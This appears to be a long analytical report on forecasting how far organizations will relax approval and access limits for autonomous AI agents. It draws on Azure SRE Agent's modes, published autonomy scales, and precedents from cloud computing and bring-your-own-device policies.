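# Predicting how far organizations will loosen their permissions for autonomous AI agents

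## What it means to loosen an agent's permissions, and how to forecast it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools and other software. A company that uses one must decide which systems it can access and when a person must approve its actions. Companies have been loosening these limits, letting agents take actions that a person used to approve. Organizations have faced similar decisions with cloud computing, personal phones, USB drives and automated trading, and those cases give some basis for estimating how far the loosening will go and what kind of incident would stop it.

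Customers can loosen the permissions of Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent in steps. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.) The agent watches the applications that a customer runs on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and the customer's choice of mode determines what it may do about a fault. Suppose an application slows down because it is short of memory. In read-only mode, the agent can diagnose the fault and suggest a restart, which a person then carries out. In review mode, as Microsoft describes it, the agent proposes the restart, notes that it may cause 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, and waits for an administrator to press Approve or Deny. In autonomous mode, it restarts the application at once and reports afterwards.

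Loosening covers any change that gives an agent wider access, fewer required approvals or longer unattended work, so the vendor's defaults matter as well. Microsoft's *Create and use an Azure SRE Agent (preview)*, the guide to the July 2025 trial version, stated that any action would require the customer's approval, though the company already offered an autonomous mode. By June 2026 new agents still started in review mode, but automatic responses to incidents and scheduled tasks ran autonomously by default. The same documentation recommends review mode for incidents on live production systems.

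### What an agent can do and what it may do

A permission is what an organization authorizes an agent to access and do, as opposed to what the agent is able to do. Microsoft's agent is able to issue any command that Azure's command-line tool accepts, but it starts with read-only access, and Microsoft blocks it from deleting anything or touching the vault where customers keep passwords and keys. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil, compares this to a workplace, where an employee may be able to do a job alone and still have to ask first.

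Autonomy is how far an agent acts without a person deciding or approving its actions. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat it as a design decision separate from capability. On their account, a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent that can only use a calculator has a lot if it runs unsupervised in the background all day. Better models therefore make loosening permissions more attractive, but somebody still has to change the settings.

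The traditional limit on permissions is least privilege, the security principle of granting only the access a task requires. Microsoft advises customers to give its agent access to a single resource at first, and to a whole subscription only for development and testing. But when the agent lacks the access a job needs, it prompts a user to let it use theirs temporarily, so one click can widen a narrow permission.

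### Four dimensions of permission

An auditor could measure a permission along four dimensions. Reach is the set of systems and data the agent can access, with reading and writing counted separately. Approval covers the actions a person must agree to beforehand. Duration is how long the agent works, in hours or steps, before anyone checks on it. Reversibility is whether someone can undo what the agent did, and how much effort or money that would take. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), a method for planning agent deployments, has organizations write down several of these in an "operating envelope" that lists the accounts, data and tools an agent may use, the approvals it needs, how long its mandate lasts and how to revoke it.

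Duration matters because errors accumulate. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), a paper on software engineering with agents, notes that if a task takes *n* steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95% per step, a 20-step task succeeds about 36% of the time. Raising that to 90% would require about 99.5% per step. The paper treats the formula as an upper bound in practice, since one mistake can cause others. That seems too strong, because an agent can do better than the formula if it notices and repairs its mistakes, or if its failures cluster in a few bad runs. Still, the formula is right that longer tasks are harder to complete without error, which is why an agent that does well for ten minutes may not be fit to work all night.

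*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), gives executing a trade, deleting a database and sending an external email as examples of irreversible acts. Microsoft's design may let an agent send such an email without approval, even though a person must approve a restart that takes a minute. Its Review mode puts Approve and Deny buttons only on operations that change Azure infrastructure. The agent sends emails and chat messages based on its own reasoning and the customer's standing instructions, unless the customer adds further controls.

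A company can also loosen one dimension and tighten another in the same week, for instance by dropping the approval step for restarts but confining the agent to one application. There is no general way to decide whether the agent then has more permission or less, so forecasters have to specify which dimension they are predicting.

### The Allowed Autonomy Levels

Published scales reduce these dimensions to a single ranking. The one that Zheng and colleagues designed for ExxonMobil's internal reviews has five Allowed Autonomy Levels, each with a nickname for the person's role.

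| Level | Human role | What the agent may do | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Hands on | Carry out one bounded task when a person calls it | An error within a single call, which the caller corrects |
| A2 | Instructions on | Analyse and recommend; people carry out every action | Bad advice that leads to a bad human decision |
| A3 | Eyes on | Carry out multi-step work under supervision, with approval, a way back or some other mitigation | An unwanted action, which supervision and reversal help to limit |
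| A4 | Mind on | Pursue a goal within constraints fixed in advance, with no approval of individual steps; actions may be irreversible | A flaw in the design or the specification |
| A5 | Mind off | Make and carry out decisions under policies that people set beforehand | A breakdown in governance or accountability |

A separate scale, C1 to C5, rates the agent's capability and sets a ceiling on its allowed level. The paper describes two deployed systems, and both run one level below that ceiling. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is capable of A4 but runs at A3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt downstream systems that use the data. The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could run at A3, but ExxonMobil limits it to giving advice, at A2, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well.

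Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to operate at A1 through A3. They all work for one company, in an industry where mistakes can injure people, and they give no count to support their judgment. A software firm whose agents edit code under version control might well operate at higher levels.

The scale also may not register the removal of an approval step as a change of level. An agent that waits for approval before each restart is at A3, but on a fair reading, an agent that restarts without asking is also at A3, provided that someone is watching and can reverse the action. Cuneo and colleagues place a boundary between levels at the approval step. On their scale, which runs from 0 to 4, an agent at level 2 needs explicit approval for each consequential external action, while an agent at level 3 may carry out a defined class of such actions without it. Their boundary is more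 useful for tracking whether human approval is going away.

### Graduated autonomy

Under graduated autonomy, an organization relaxes its approval rules for a given kind of task as an agent proves reliable at it. Microsoft recommends a simple version in which the organization watches what the agent proposes for two to four weeks, then lets it act alone on the patterns that reviewers consistently approve. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) sketches a software team that lets routine updates to third-party code run unattended but requires a human-approved plan for any change to the login system, and revisits both settings after a quarter's experience. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working system for scientific computing that still gives its agent little autonomy. The agent may read, and may edit files in the user's own directories, without asking, but every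 job it submits needs approval until there is evidence that approval is unnecessary.

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, turn the idea into a rule. They track each skill separately and compute a correction rate, the share of outputs in a batch that a person had to correct. An agent is promoted only if that rate is below a fixed threshold and lower than it was three batches earlier, its quality score (where one exists) is high enough, and a named human authorizes the promotion. It is demoted automatically when quality drops. Taken literally, the rule would not promote an agent that never needed correcting, because its correction rate could not fall below zero, though this is easy to fix.

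Weber and Taneja acknowledge a harder problem, which is that a reviewer may make few corrections either because the agent is competent or because the reviewer has stopped checking. They recommend planting test errors to find out which. Microsoft's two to four weeks of approvals are ambiguous in the same way. Weber and Taneja's own pilot, which used 40 to 60 prompts per condition and an AI model as judge, tested the quality scoring but not the promotion rule. A clean record is also weak evidence about rare disasters. After a hundred successful runs in a row, the failure rate could still be almost 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore proposes minimum thresholds for consistency and safety before an agent leaves a sandboxed pilot, modeled on aircraft certification, and stricter requirements as autonomy rises.

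If companies do follow this approach, they can be expected to loosen permissions task by task and, after an incident, to withdraw an agent's permission only for the task it failed at. Forecasters can tell only from organizations' records whether they respond this selectively to a bad failure.

### Forecasting from past cases

Reference-class forecasting uses that record. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) illustrates it with a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose team was writing a school curriculum in Israel. Team members guessed that they needed another 18 to 30 months. One of them, a curriculum expert, then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years, and Kahneman's team ended up taking eight.

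First, the forecaster picks a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to base a forecast on. Second, the forecaster finds the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in that class. For a quantity such as cost, the forecaster uses the whole spread of results instead. Third, the forecaster places the new case within that record and adjusts for known differences. Flyvbjerg uses this order because people who start from the details of their own project tend to be too optimistic.

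The method usually needs at least 20 to 30 past projects, according to the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018). This report has only eight cases: cloud computing, personal phones, connected apps, the ChatGPT bans, the OpenClaw bans, USB drives, Office macros and automated trading. If an outcome occurred in two of the eight, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 3% to 65%, and even that range assumes the cases are independent, which they are not. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) adds that finding past projects with valid data is the hardest part, and that forecasters who rely on memory mostly recall successes.

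The main weakness, though, is the choice of class. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach pointed out in 1949, in a passage quoted in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026), that a single event belongs to many classes and each can give it a different probability. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this problem affects versions of all the main interpretations of probability, including those that define it as a frequency. An AI agent is a service rented from a vendor, which suggests cloud computing as the precedent. But it also runs instructions that may be hidden in a document, as Office macros do, and makes decisions faster than people can follow, as trading programs do. Flyvbjerg concedes that the choice is harder for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that a forecast based on precedent may miss outcomes more extreme than any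 precedent.

*A Unifying Perspective*, by contrast, argues that people construct probabilities and that dependence on a reference class is not a defect. Either way, the forecaster has to state the class and show how much the forecast changes under a different one. Calling an analogy "the outside view" is no substitute for this. The essay *Taboo "Outside View"* criticizes the use of the phrase for many kinds of reasoning besides reference classes.

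### Reversal, pause and added condition

Outcomes need fixed definitions before anyone can count them. A reversal is a withdrawal, lasting at least two years, of a permission for a whole class of technology. A pause is a withdrawal that ends within two years. An added condition is a new control that an organization places on a permission after an incident, instead of withdrawing it.

Suppose an agent restarts the wrong server and takes down a retailer's website. The retailer might respond by banning all agents from its live systems. That is a reversal if the ban is still in place two years later, and a pause if the retailer lifts it after three months. If the agents keep their access but may restart only one server at a time, the retailer has added a condition. Replacing one vendor's agent with another's is none of these, because agents in general still have the permission.

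Some cases will be hard to classify. If the retailer brings back human approval for every restart, it has added a condition to the agent's permission to restart servers, but it has also withdrawn the agent's permission to restart them unattended. Forecasters therefore need to specify which permission they are studying first. The two-year threshold is also arbitrary, and it delays the classification of recent events, so a ban from the summer of 2026 can't be called a reversal until the summer of 2028.

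### Adoption and authority

Most historical data measure whether firms use a technology, but forecasting agent permissions means predicting what firms will let the technology do. Cuneo and colleagues observe that the same model can power an assistant that only looks things up or an agent with authority to alter a company's records. A company using either would answer yes to a survey question about whether it uses AI agents.

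Adoption and authority can change independently. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, AI coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because they worked alongside a person instead of replacing one. They were widely adopted but had little authority. A customer who switches Microsoft's agent from review to autonomous mode gives it more authority without changing any adoption figure, and a customer who switches it back after an accident still counts as a user. Steady growth in the use of cloud services or agents is therefore weak evidence that firms never took permissions back.

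Adoption sets an upper limit on formal authorization, since a company cannot formally authorize an agent it does not use. If 60% of companies used agents, anywhere from zero to 60% of all companies could let them change live systems unattended.

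## Cloud computing: security worries stayed while the veto disappeared

Cloud computing means renting servers and storage in a provider's data centers over the internet instead of owning the machines. When Amazon began selling these services in 2006, customers had to give an outside firm custody of their applications and data, and security staff at many companies objected. By late 2021, 96% of the organizations that the software company Flexera (2022) surveyed were using a public cloud, meaning one that many customers share, yet 85% still called security a challenge. Companies had greatly expanded what they allowed while their stated worry had hardly changed, which suggests that surveys of executives' worries are a poor way to forecast what they will allow.

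### The refusals of 2008 to 2010

In *IT Cloud Services User Survey, pt.2* (2008), the market research firm IDC asked 244 IT executives and their business colleagues to rate nine possible problems with the cloud. Security came first by a wide margin. Vander Veen, in *Cloud Computing Survey Shows Growing Acceptance*, reported that three quarters of respondents ranked security as their top concern, which is probably a misreading. Respondents rated each problem separately, so the figure is the share who gave security a high rating, and the same person could have rated all nine problems highly.

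IDC repeated the survey in 2009 with 263 respondents from a very similar group, and security came first again, at 87% (Gens, 2009, *New IDC IT Cloud Services Survey*). Network Computing's *IDC Survey* (2010) presented that figure as news the following June. The rise from 75% a year earlier could come entirely from a change in how IDC counted answers. The slides by IDC's chief analyst, Gens, in *Bringing Cloud Into the Enterprise*, count every answer of 3, 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, whereas IDC's 2008 chart of the cloud's benefits counted only 4s and 5s. If the 2008 chart of problems also counted only 4s and 5s, adding the people who chose the middle of the scale could explain the whole increase.

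In the third quarter of 2009, Forrester, another research firm, surveyed more than 2,200 technology decision-makers in North America and Europe. Among respondents from enterprises (companies with at least 1,000 employees, in most of these surveys), 49% gave security and privacy as their top reason for not using cloud computing. Only 3% of enterprises were renting pay-per-use virtual servers, about the same as in 2008. Some of those companies may have had little need for the cloud and picked security because it sounded responsible. Even so, a company's stated reason for not using the cloud is much better evidence of a veto than a high score on a list of worries.

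Companies were also cautious about what they would put in the cloud. In 2010, ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security managers, surveyed 1,809 of its US members. Nearly half thought the cloud's risks outweighed its benefits, and only 10% worked for organizations that planned to use it for mission-critical services, according to Security Today's *Survey* (2010). Gens also thought that customers' worries outweighed the attractions for the moment, but the companies on his panel expected to raise the cloud's share of their IT budgets from 14.4% in 2010 to 20.2% in 2013.

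### Whether the objections faded

The longest series of figures comes from an annual survey by RightScale, which sold cloud management software, and Flexera, which bought RightScale in 2018 and has continued the survey. Both companies had a commercial interest in the answers. Flexera said it bought RightScale to help customers control their cloud spending, so a finding that cost is the main problem helps sell its products. This interest may affect which questions the company asks and which results it puts in the headline, though it is no reason to think the numbers are false.

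The early reports weakly support the idea that objections faded. In enterprises, the share of central IT staff (those in the company-wide technology department) who called security a significant challenge fell from 47% in 2014 to 41% in 2015, according to RightScale (2015). But the samples were small. TV Technology's *Summarizing the 2014 State of the Cloud* reports 254 enterprise respondents in 2014, and RightScale had 306 the next year. Even if all of them had worked in central IT, chance alone could have produced a difference of about eight points, which is more than the six-point fall.

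URENIO's *Business Models* (2016), a digest from a Greek research group, recorded that a lack of resources or expertise (32%) passed security (29%) as the most common significant challenge in 2016. The gap is small, since each percentage in the survey has a margin of error of about three points. APMdigest's *Cloud Value Expanding With Greater Adoption, Survey Says* reported that 38% of beginners called security a significant challenge, against 18% of the heaviest users. Kim Weins, RightScale's vice president of marketing, said in SiliconANGLE's *State of the Cloud* (2016) that concern about security "drops precipitously" with experience.

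That could mean that using the cloud reassures people, but it could equally mean that companies with fewer worries moved first and so were heavy users by the time of the survey. Each year's survey used a new sample instead of following the same companies, so the results can't separate the two explanations. Later results also showed the opposite pattern. In Flexera's 2022 report, security was the top challenge for heavy users, while light users most often named a lack of expertise. Flexera noted that companies were moving more systems with legal compliance requirements into the cloud, which would give experienced users more to worry about.

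The change in wording matters more than any of these movements. RightScale (2018) found that 77% of respondents called security a challenge and 29% called it a significant challenge. Earlier headlines used the narrower measure and later ones used the wider, so comparing 29% in 2016 with 85% in 2022 would wrongly suggest that worry had tripled. The table lists the two measures separately.

| Report year | Security a "significant" challenge | Security a challenge of any size | Position of security |
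|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 29% | | Second, after lack of expertise |
| 2017 | 25% | | Tied for first with expertise and spending |
| 2018 | 29% | 77% | First |
| 2019 | | 76% to 79% | Behind governance, expertise and spending |
| 2022 | | 85% | First |
| 2026 | | 82% | Second, after cost |

The 2017 figures are from APMdigest's *2017 State of the Cloud Report*. Flexera (2019) gave only a range for its five leading challenges, which were nearly tied. Security shows no lasting decline on either measure. It fell four points on the narrow measure and then regained them, and on the wide one it has been slightly higher since 2022 than before.

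According to Flexera's *2026 State of the Cloud Report* (2026), cost, at 85%, outranked security for the fourth year in a row, "after a decade with security in the lead." Security was not first in Flexera's own 2016 and 2019 reports, which contradicts the claim about the decade. Security did not become a minor concern when cost overtook it.

Surveys by other companies also found that the worry persisted. In Palo Alto Networks' *2018 Cloud Security Report* (2018), 91% of cybersecurity professionals were at least moderately concerned about public cloud security, up 11 points from a year earlier. Palo Alto Networks sells security products, so its interest is the opposite of Flexera's. In a 2016 survey described in Microsoft's *New survey shows hybrid is leading approach*, 50% of respondents called security a benefit of the cloud and 50% called it a barrier. Microsoft, which sells cloud services,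 reported that concern had fallen overall but acknowledged that security was still the top worry.

The two surveys reached different people, whose answers meant different things for their companies' decisions. Forrester's respondents in 2009 bought technology of all kinds, and many were explaining why they stayed out of the cloud. In Flexera's 2022 survey, 60% of respondents worked in a central cloud team. For them a "challenge" was part of the job, and the sample was unlikely to include a security manager who had kept a company out of the cloud. The surveys show that widespread worry was compatible with almost universal use, at least among the kind of organizations Flexera reaches, but they can't show exactly how many vetoes remained.

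### Wide use and slow depth

Most companies tried the cloud long before they depended on it. In January 2015, 93% of the organizations in RightScale's survey were running applications in cloud infrastructure or experimenting with it. Yet 68% of enterprises ran less than a fifth of their applications there. Software development and testing was one of the uses best suited to the cloud, but only 38% did all or most of it there, and only 30% ran all or most of their web applications there.

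Enterprises ran 32% of their workloads (applications and other computing jobs) in public clouds in both 2017 and 2018, and 33% in 2019. Flexera's figure reached 49% in the 2022 report and 54% in the 2026 report. Some of the jump after 2019 may come from a change in the sample. About a fifth of the 2019 respondents used RightScale's product, whereas by 2022 Flexera surveyed a panel independent of its customers. Still, twenty years after Amazon began selling cloud services, large companies were running a little over half of their workloads in public clouds.

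Companies also overestimated how fast their use of public clouds would grow. In the 2015 survey, 13% of enterprises had more than 1,000 virtual machines in public clouds, and 27% expected to have that many within a year. (A virtual machine is a server simulated in software, so that several can share one physical computer.) SiliconANGLE reported that the share was 17% a year later.

Enterprises' forecast was exactly right for private clouds, which use similar technology on equipment reserved for one company. At first 22% of enterprises had more than 1,000 virtual machines in them, 31% expected to, and 31% did. One explanation for the difference from public clouds is that planners underestimated the additional approvals and trust in outsiders needed to move to a public cloud. Another is that companies could increase their private cloud numbers more easily, by adding cloud features to servers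 they already had and relabeling them. RightScale raised the second possibility, and both could be true.

Companies continued to overestimate how fast their cloud use would grow. During the pandemic, 90% of Flexera's respondents predicted that their cloud use would be higher than originally planned, and 66% later said that it was. In the 2022 report, enterprises expected to run 55% of their workloads in public clouds within twelve months. In the 2026 report, based on a survey from the winter of 2025, the figure was still one point below that. The surveys covered different companies each year, so they show how well the group predicted, not how well any one company did. This suggests that executives' plans for agents over the next year will indicate the direction of change better than its pace, but three comparisons are too few to show how much to discount those plans.

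### What answered the objections

One reason security worries stopped blocking cloud adoption was the argument that companies' own data centers were not necessarily safer. Michael Pearl, a partner at PricewaterhouseCoopers, told Network Computing in 2010 that breaches happened all the time in those data centers, where security often lacked resources, while a cloud provider had to be good at security. Many customers came to agree. In Oracle and KPMG (2018), a survey by a cloud seller and a consulting firm, most respondents kept sensitive data in the cloud and many rated its security as at least equal to their own. The review *A survey study on major technical barriers affecting the decision to adopt* (2017) cites findings that 56% saw the cloud as a way to improve security.

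Providers and customers also divided the security work, an arrangement known as shared responsibility. For rented servers, the provider typically secures the buildings, the hardware and the software that separates one customer from another. The customer secures what it installs, decides who has access to its data and sets its own network rules. Oracle and KPMG (2019) urged providers to explain this division because many customers did not understand their own responsibilities. Shared responsibility let security departments check specific controls instead of raising a general objection. Customers could still make serious mistakes, even in a well-protected data center.

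Certification reduced repeated security checks. An independent auditor examines a provider's controls against a published standard, and each customer can rely on the result. US government agencies each reviewed the security of cloud services themselves until the government created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) in 2011. Under FedRAMP, the provider documents a standard set of controls, which is stricter for more sensitive data, and an accredited assessor tests them. Once one agency has authorized the service, others can reuse the evidence, though each still makes its own decision. The provider has to keep reporting on vulnerabilities after authorization.

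An official who approved a certified service could point to an audit if something went wrong, which may have mattered as much as the audit's effect on security. Weins attributed customers' improved perception of security to certifications, new security features, better practices and outside specialists. She did not separate the effects of these four, and neither does any survey cited here.

Central IT departments changed from gatekeepers into brokers that selected approved cloud services and offered them to other departments. In 2014 only 18% of enterprise respondents in business units thought central IT should have this role. RightScale thought business units wanted a smaller role for central IT partly because they found it too cautious. A year later 40% of business-unit respondents supported the broker role, the same share as in central IT. By then 43% of enterprises had an internal portal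 for ordering cloud services, and 80% of those with a portal could deliver a server in under an hour, up from 40%. A department that could get an approved server that quickly had less reason to open an account without telling anyone.

However, the controls came after the loosening. In 2015 most enterprises lacked basic elements of cloud governance, including rules for approving cloud use and guidelines on which applications should move. According to URENIO's digest, the share of organizations with approval policies rose from 30% to 38% by 2016, when 95% were already using or trying the cloud. Central cloud teams spread even more slowly, from 44% of organizations in 2018 to 71% in Flexera's 2026 report. If companies follow the same order with agents, many will widen access first and write the rules over the following years.

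### The Snowden disclosures

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had taken from the US National Security Agency. Some described PRISM, a program through which the agency obtained users' data from American internet companies. These documents supported foreign companies' fear that an American provider might hand over their data.

Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated in August 2013 that US cloud providers would lose $22 billion to $35 billion over three years, assuming that foreign competitors took 10% to 20% of the US providers' market abroad. James Staten, an analyst at Forrester, argued that the loss could reach $180 billion by 2016, because American customers might leave too and providers in other countries would also lose business. There was some early evidence for both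 estimates. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, 10% of respondents outside the United States said they had cancelled a project with an American provider.

Amazon's cloud revenue still rose from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016, according to its accounts. Castro predicted a loss relative to what providers would otherwise have sold. Nobody can observe that, so the growth does not strictly refute the prediction. Amazon's figures also combine American and foreign customers. But the growth is very hard to reconcile with a general withdrawal of permission. If foreign customers did hold back, growth elsewhere more than made up for it.

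Customers asked for new conditions instead. Privacy worries increased, reaching 31% of respondents in a 2014 survey reported in eWeek's *Cloud Computing Adoption Grows, but Hurdles Remain*, and providers opened more data centers in Europe so that customers could keep data there. Microsoft went furthest, announcing a German cloud in 2015 in which a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary would control access to customers' data, so that Microsoft could not hand the data over by itself. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers for it in 2018 and closed it in 2021. Too few customers bought this stricter version to keep it going, probably in part because it had a narrower range of features.

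By the definitions used here, Snowden's disclosures led most companies to add conditions and some to reverse course or pause. The cancelled projects could be reversals or pauses, since the survey did not establish whether those companies later returned. The disclosures also differed from a typical breach because few customers could tell whether the agency had taken their data or could point to any loss.

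### The Capital One breach

In July 2019 Capital One, an American bank, announced that an intruder had obtained personal information about some 106 million people in the United States and Canada, mostly from credit card applications. The data were on Amazon's cloud, and the intruder, Paige Thompson, was a former Amazon employee. The breach gave opponents of putting bank records in the cloud a very strong argument.

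Thompson exploited a firewall that the bank had misconfigured. She got it to send a request to an internal Amazon service, which returned temporary credentials for the firewall's account. That account had permission to list and read the bank's stored files, far more than a firewall needs, so she could copy them. The bank was responsible for setting these permissions and had broken the rule of least privilege. Amazon's design made the mistake easier to exploit, because the internal service gave out credentials in reply to a simple request. In November 2019 Amazon introduced a version that was harder to trick this way, though customers initially had to opt in.

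The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, fined Capital One $80 million in August 2020. It faulted the bank for failing to assess risks effectively before moving significant operations to the public cloud, and for being slow to correct the deficiencies. The fine equaled about five days of the bank's 2019 profit. The bank later agreed to pay $190 million to settle customers' claims. The regulator ordered the bank to improve its controls but did not order it to move its data back out of the cloud.

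Capital One did not choose to leave the public cloud after its 2019 breach. It closed the last of its own data centers in 2020 and ran entirely on the public cloud. The breach led to an added condition on its cloud use, where many people might have expected a reversal. But the bank was already several years into the move and had shut most of its old facilities, so going back would have meant rebuilding them. IDC's respondents had listed the difficulty of bringing systems back in-house among their worries in 2009. A similar breach in 2012, when banks still had their data centers and staff, might have ended differently. Capital One is therefore good evidence about organizations that have already given up the old way of working, but weaker evidence about those still running the old and new systems together.

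Breaches at companies that sell finished software over the internet raise a separate problem, because customers often give such software access to other systems.

### Returns to companies' own servers

Some companies did move at least some of their data or applications from the cloud back to their own equipment, which the industry calls repatriation. In Flexera's 2026 report, the shares of cloud workloads and of cloud data that organizations had repatriated each rose by two percentage points in a year. Flexera suggested that companies were running each workload where it made most sense, but it published no breakdown of their reasons. The share of enterprise workloads in public clouds also rose by two points over the same period, so new workloads more than replaced those that left.

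In the best-documented departures from the cloud, companies left to save money. Dropbox, the file-storage company, moved most of its customers' files from Amazon to its own data centers and told investors in 2018 that the change had cut its operating costs by about $75 million over two years. 37signals, a small software firm, announced in 2022 that it would leave the cloud after spending $3.2 million on it in a year. Both had large, steady demand, which makes it cheaper to own servers than to rent them. Neither company decided that the cloud was too dangerous or told its staff to stop using outside services.

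A company that moves systems out of the cloud to save money is therefore not making a reversal in the sense used here, because it still permits cloud use and could resume it if the price fell. A company that did so for security would also make a rule, for example that nobody may store customer records with an outside provider. Some companies have surely made such rules, though their number is unknown without a breakdown of motives. There were too few of them to stop the cloud's share from growing, and Capital One did not join them, though it had more reason to than almost any other company.

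## Personal phones at work: permission granted in exchange for control

Under a bring-your-own-device (BYOD) policy, employees use their own phones, tablets or laptops to reach their employer's email, files and applications. Unlike a move to the cloud, which entrusts company data to a provider with a contract and professional security staff, BYOD entrusts it to employees, who lose their phones and install whatever apps they like. Most IT departments refused at first. Many later agreed on condition that they could control part of the phone, though a large share of companies allowed access without obtaining that control.

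### From refusal to support

Apple released the first iPhone in June 2007. That week Ken Dulaney, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, advised IT managers to refuse requests to connect it to company systems, according to InformationWeek's *Gartner*. His eight objections included the $500 price, the fixed battery, and the lack of support from the main device management, security and business email products. Apple could answer many of these by changing the product. Fortune's *Gartner flips its iPhone bozo bit, gives it the green light* (2008) reported that Gartner dropped its advice in March 2008, after Apple announced features for corporate customers. Apple added support for Microsoft's corporate email system that year and a remote wipe feature in 2009, according to AppleInsider's *IBM bans Apple's Siri from its internal networks for security*.

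Forrester took longer. In December 2007 it published ten reasons not to support the iPhone, and in April 2009 a favorable report on three companies that used the phone, including Kraft Foods. By August 2010, in *iPad And iPhone*, its analyst Jaquith considered Apple's devices secure enough for most businesses, though he still preferred the BlackBerry for those with the strictest requirements.

Companies moved more slowly than their advisers. In a July 2010 survey of more than 200 IT managers, 58% neither supported the iPhone nor planned to, and 19% had it somewhere in their organization (Elmer-DeWitt, 2010, *IT Survey*). Reasons for holding out included satisfaction with existing phones (34%), cost (27%) and the iPhone's exclusivity to AT&T in the United States (14%). These total 75%, so if each manager gave a single reason, at most a quarter named security. Security was a much more common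 objection to the cloud in Forrester's 2009 survey, so it was probably a weaker barrier to phones from the start.

Executives did much to overcome IT departments' resistance. Dulaney said that an IT manager whose chief executive wanted an iPhone had to agree or risk losing the job. Gartner used the term "concierge support" for helping executives with devices that the IT department refused to everyone else. A Forrester analyst quoted in eWeek predicted that the iPhone would spread from executives to lower-ranking employees. IEEE Spectrum's *The Bring-Your-Own-Device Dilemma* suggested that IT departments might have dismissed the trend if so many early iPhone owners had not been executives.

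Other employees often did not wait for permission. Gartner's *Bring Your Own Device*, published in April 2013, reported that 44% of workers used a personal smartphone in their job, but only 34% of companies had a program that allowed it. The comparison is only suggestive, because the first figure is a share of workers and the second is a share of companies. Gartner also warned that complete bans had historically produced "stealth" IT, usually called shadow IT, which is technology that employees use for work without the IT department's approval. An IT department that refused personal phones therefore risked employees using them anyway, without any controls.

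### What each side gave up

Suppose an employee wants work email on her own phone. If her company requires the most control in return, she first enrolls the phone in mobile device management, software that lets the IT department set rules on it remotely. The company's server can then require a passcode and encryption, check the phone's operating system version, and send it commands.

The phone next creates a work container, a separate encrypted area for company email and documents. The company can stop her from copying a document out of the container into a personal app, but it usually can't read her private messages or see her photos. She also accepts remote wipe, which lets the company erase data if she loses the phone or leaves her job. Early versions erased everything, including family photos. With a container, the company can erase its own data and leave the rest.

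The last part is conditional access. When the phone tries to load her email, the company's login service checks her identity and whether the phone still meets the rules. If she has put off a security update for too long, the service blocks access until she installs it.

The employee could now choose her phone and carry only one, but she lost some control over something she had paid for. The company's data reached many more devices, though it could quickly cut off any of them. The company was also less certain of its control than it would have been with phones it owned. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *End user device security for bring-your-own-device (BYOD) deployment models* (2022) describes many of the controls as "soft limitations", partly because the employer does not own the phone.

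Many employers let staff use personal devices for work without setting a policy to control that use. Avasant's *More Companies Practice BYOD but Security a Concern* (2017) found that 59% of organizations allowed personal devices, but only 38% had formal policies on them. In Britain in 2021, 47% of businesses had staff who used personal devices for work, while 18% had a security policy on it, according to Counter Terror Business' *Businesses urged to act on cyber defences*.

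Samsung's *Is Bring Your Own Device (BYOD) Preventing Businesses from Maximizing the Value* (2022) covered 500 executives at small and mid-sized American firms. Of the firms that relied on employees' own phones, 40% had device management, compared with 93% of those that issued phones to everyone. Samsung wants companies to buy phones, so it had an interest in making BYOD look unsafe, but the British figures show a similar pattern. As with the cloud, many companies widened access first and wrote the rules later, if at all.

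### IBM's rules of 2012

IBM imposed conditions when it let employees use their own mobile devices for work. Until 2007 it allowed only BlackBerrys, and few employees had access. In 2009 it began a pilot that let staff connect their own iPhones, and in 2010 it added iPads and Android devices, according to IBM's *The New Workplace* (2011). By the spring of 2012, about 120,000 of its 440,000 employees used mobile devices to reach its network, and 80,000 of them supplied the device and paid the monthly bill, Channel Daily News reported.

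Jeanette Horan, IBM's chief information officer, reasoned that if IBM did not support the phones, employees would find their own ways to connect them. Tworek (2014), writing on IBM's blog, gave the same explanation two years later. IBM was then selling device management software and advice, so it had a commercial reason to describe personal phones as both unstoppable and manageable.

IBM employees who wanted to use their own phones for work had to unlock them with an eight-character password of letters and digits, the rule staff disliked most. IBM could wipe a phone if it went missing, and employees had to agree to a wipe when they left the company. According to IBM's 2011 paper, staff applauded a new feature that erased only company data such as email. But Horan said in 2012 that IBM had not yet used containers, which would have let it erase work applications without erasing the rest of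 the phone.

IBM also restricted what employees could do with the phones. *BYOD has Risks, IBM says NO, Siri* (Bernstein, 2012) reports that the company blocked Dropbox and similar file-transfer services, and tried to stop staff from forwarding company email to public webmail or turning their phones into Wi-Fi hotspots. IBM built its own substitute for Dropbox. It also banned Siri, Apple's voice assistant, from its networks. Siri sends spoken questions to Apple, and Horan worried that Apple might store them, according to eWeek's *IBM Bans Apple's Siri on Big Blue Networks for Security Reasons*.

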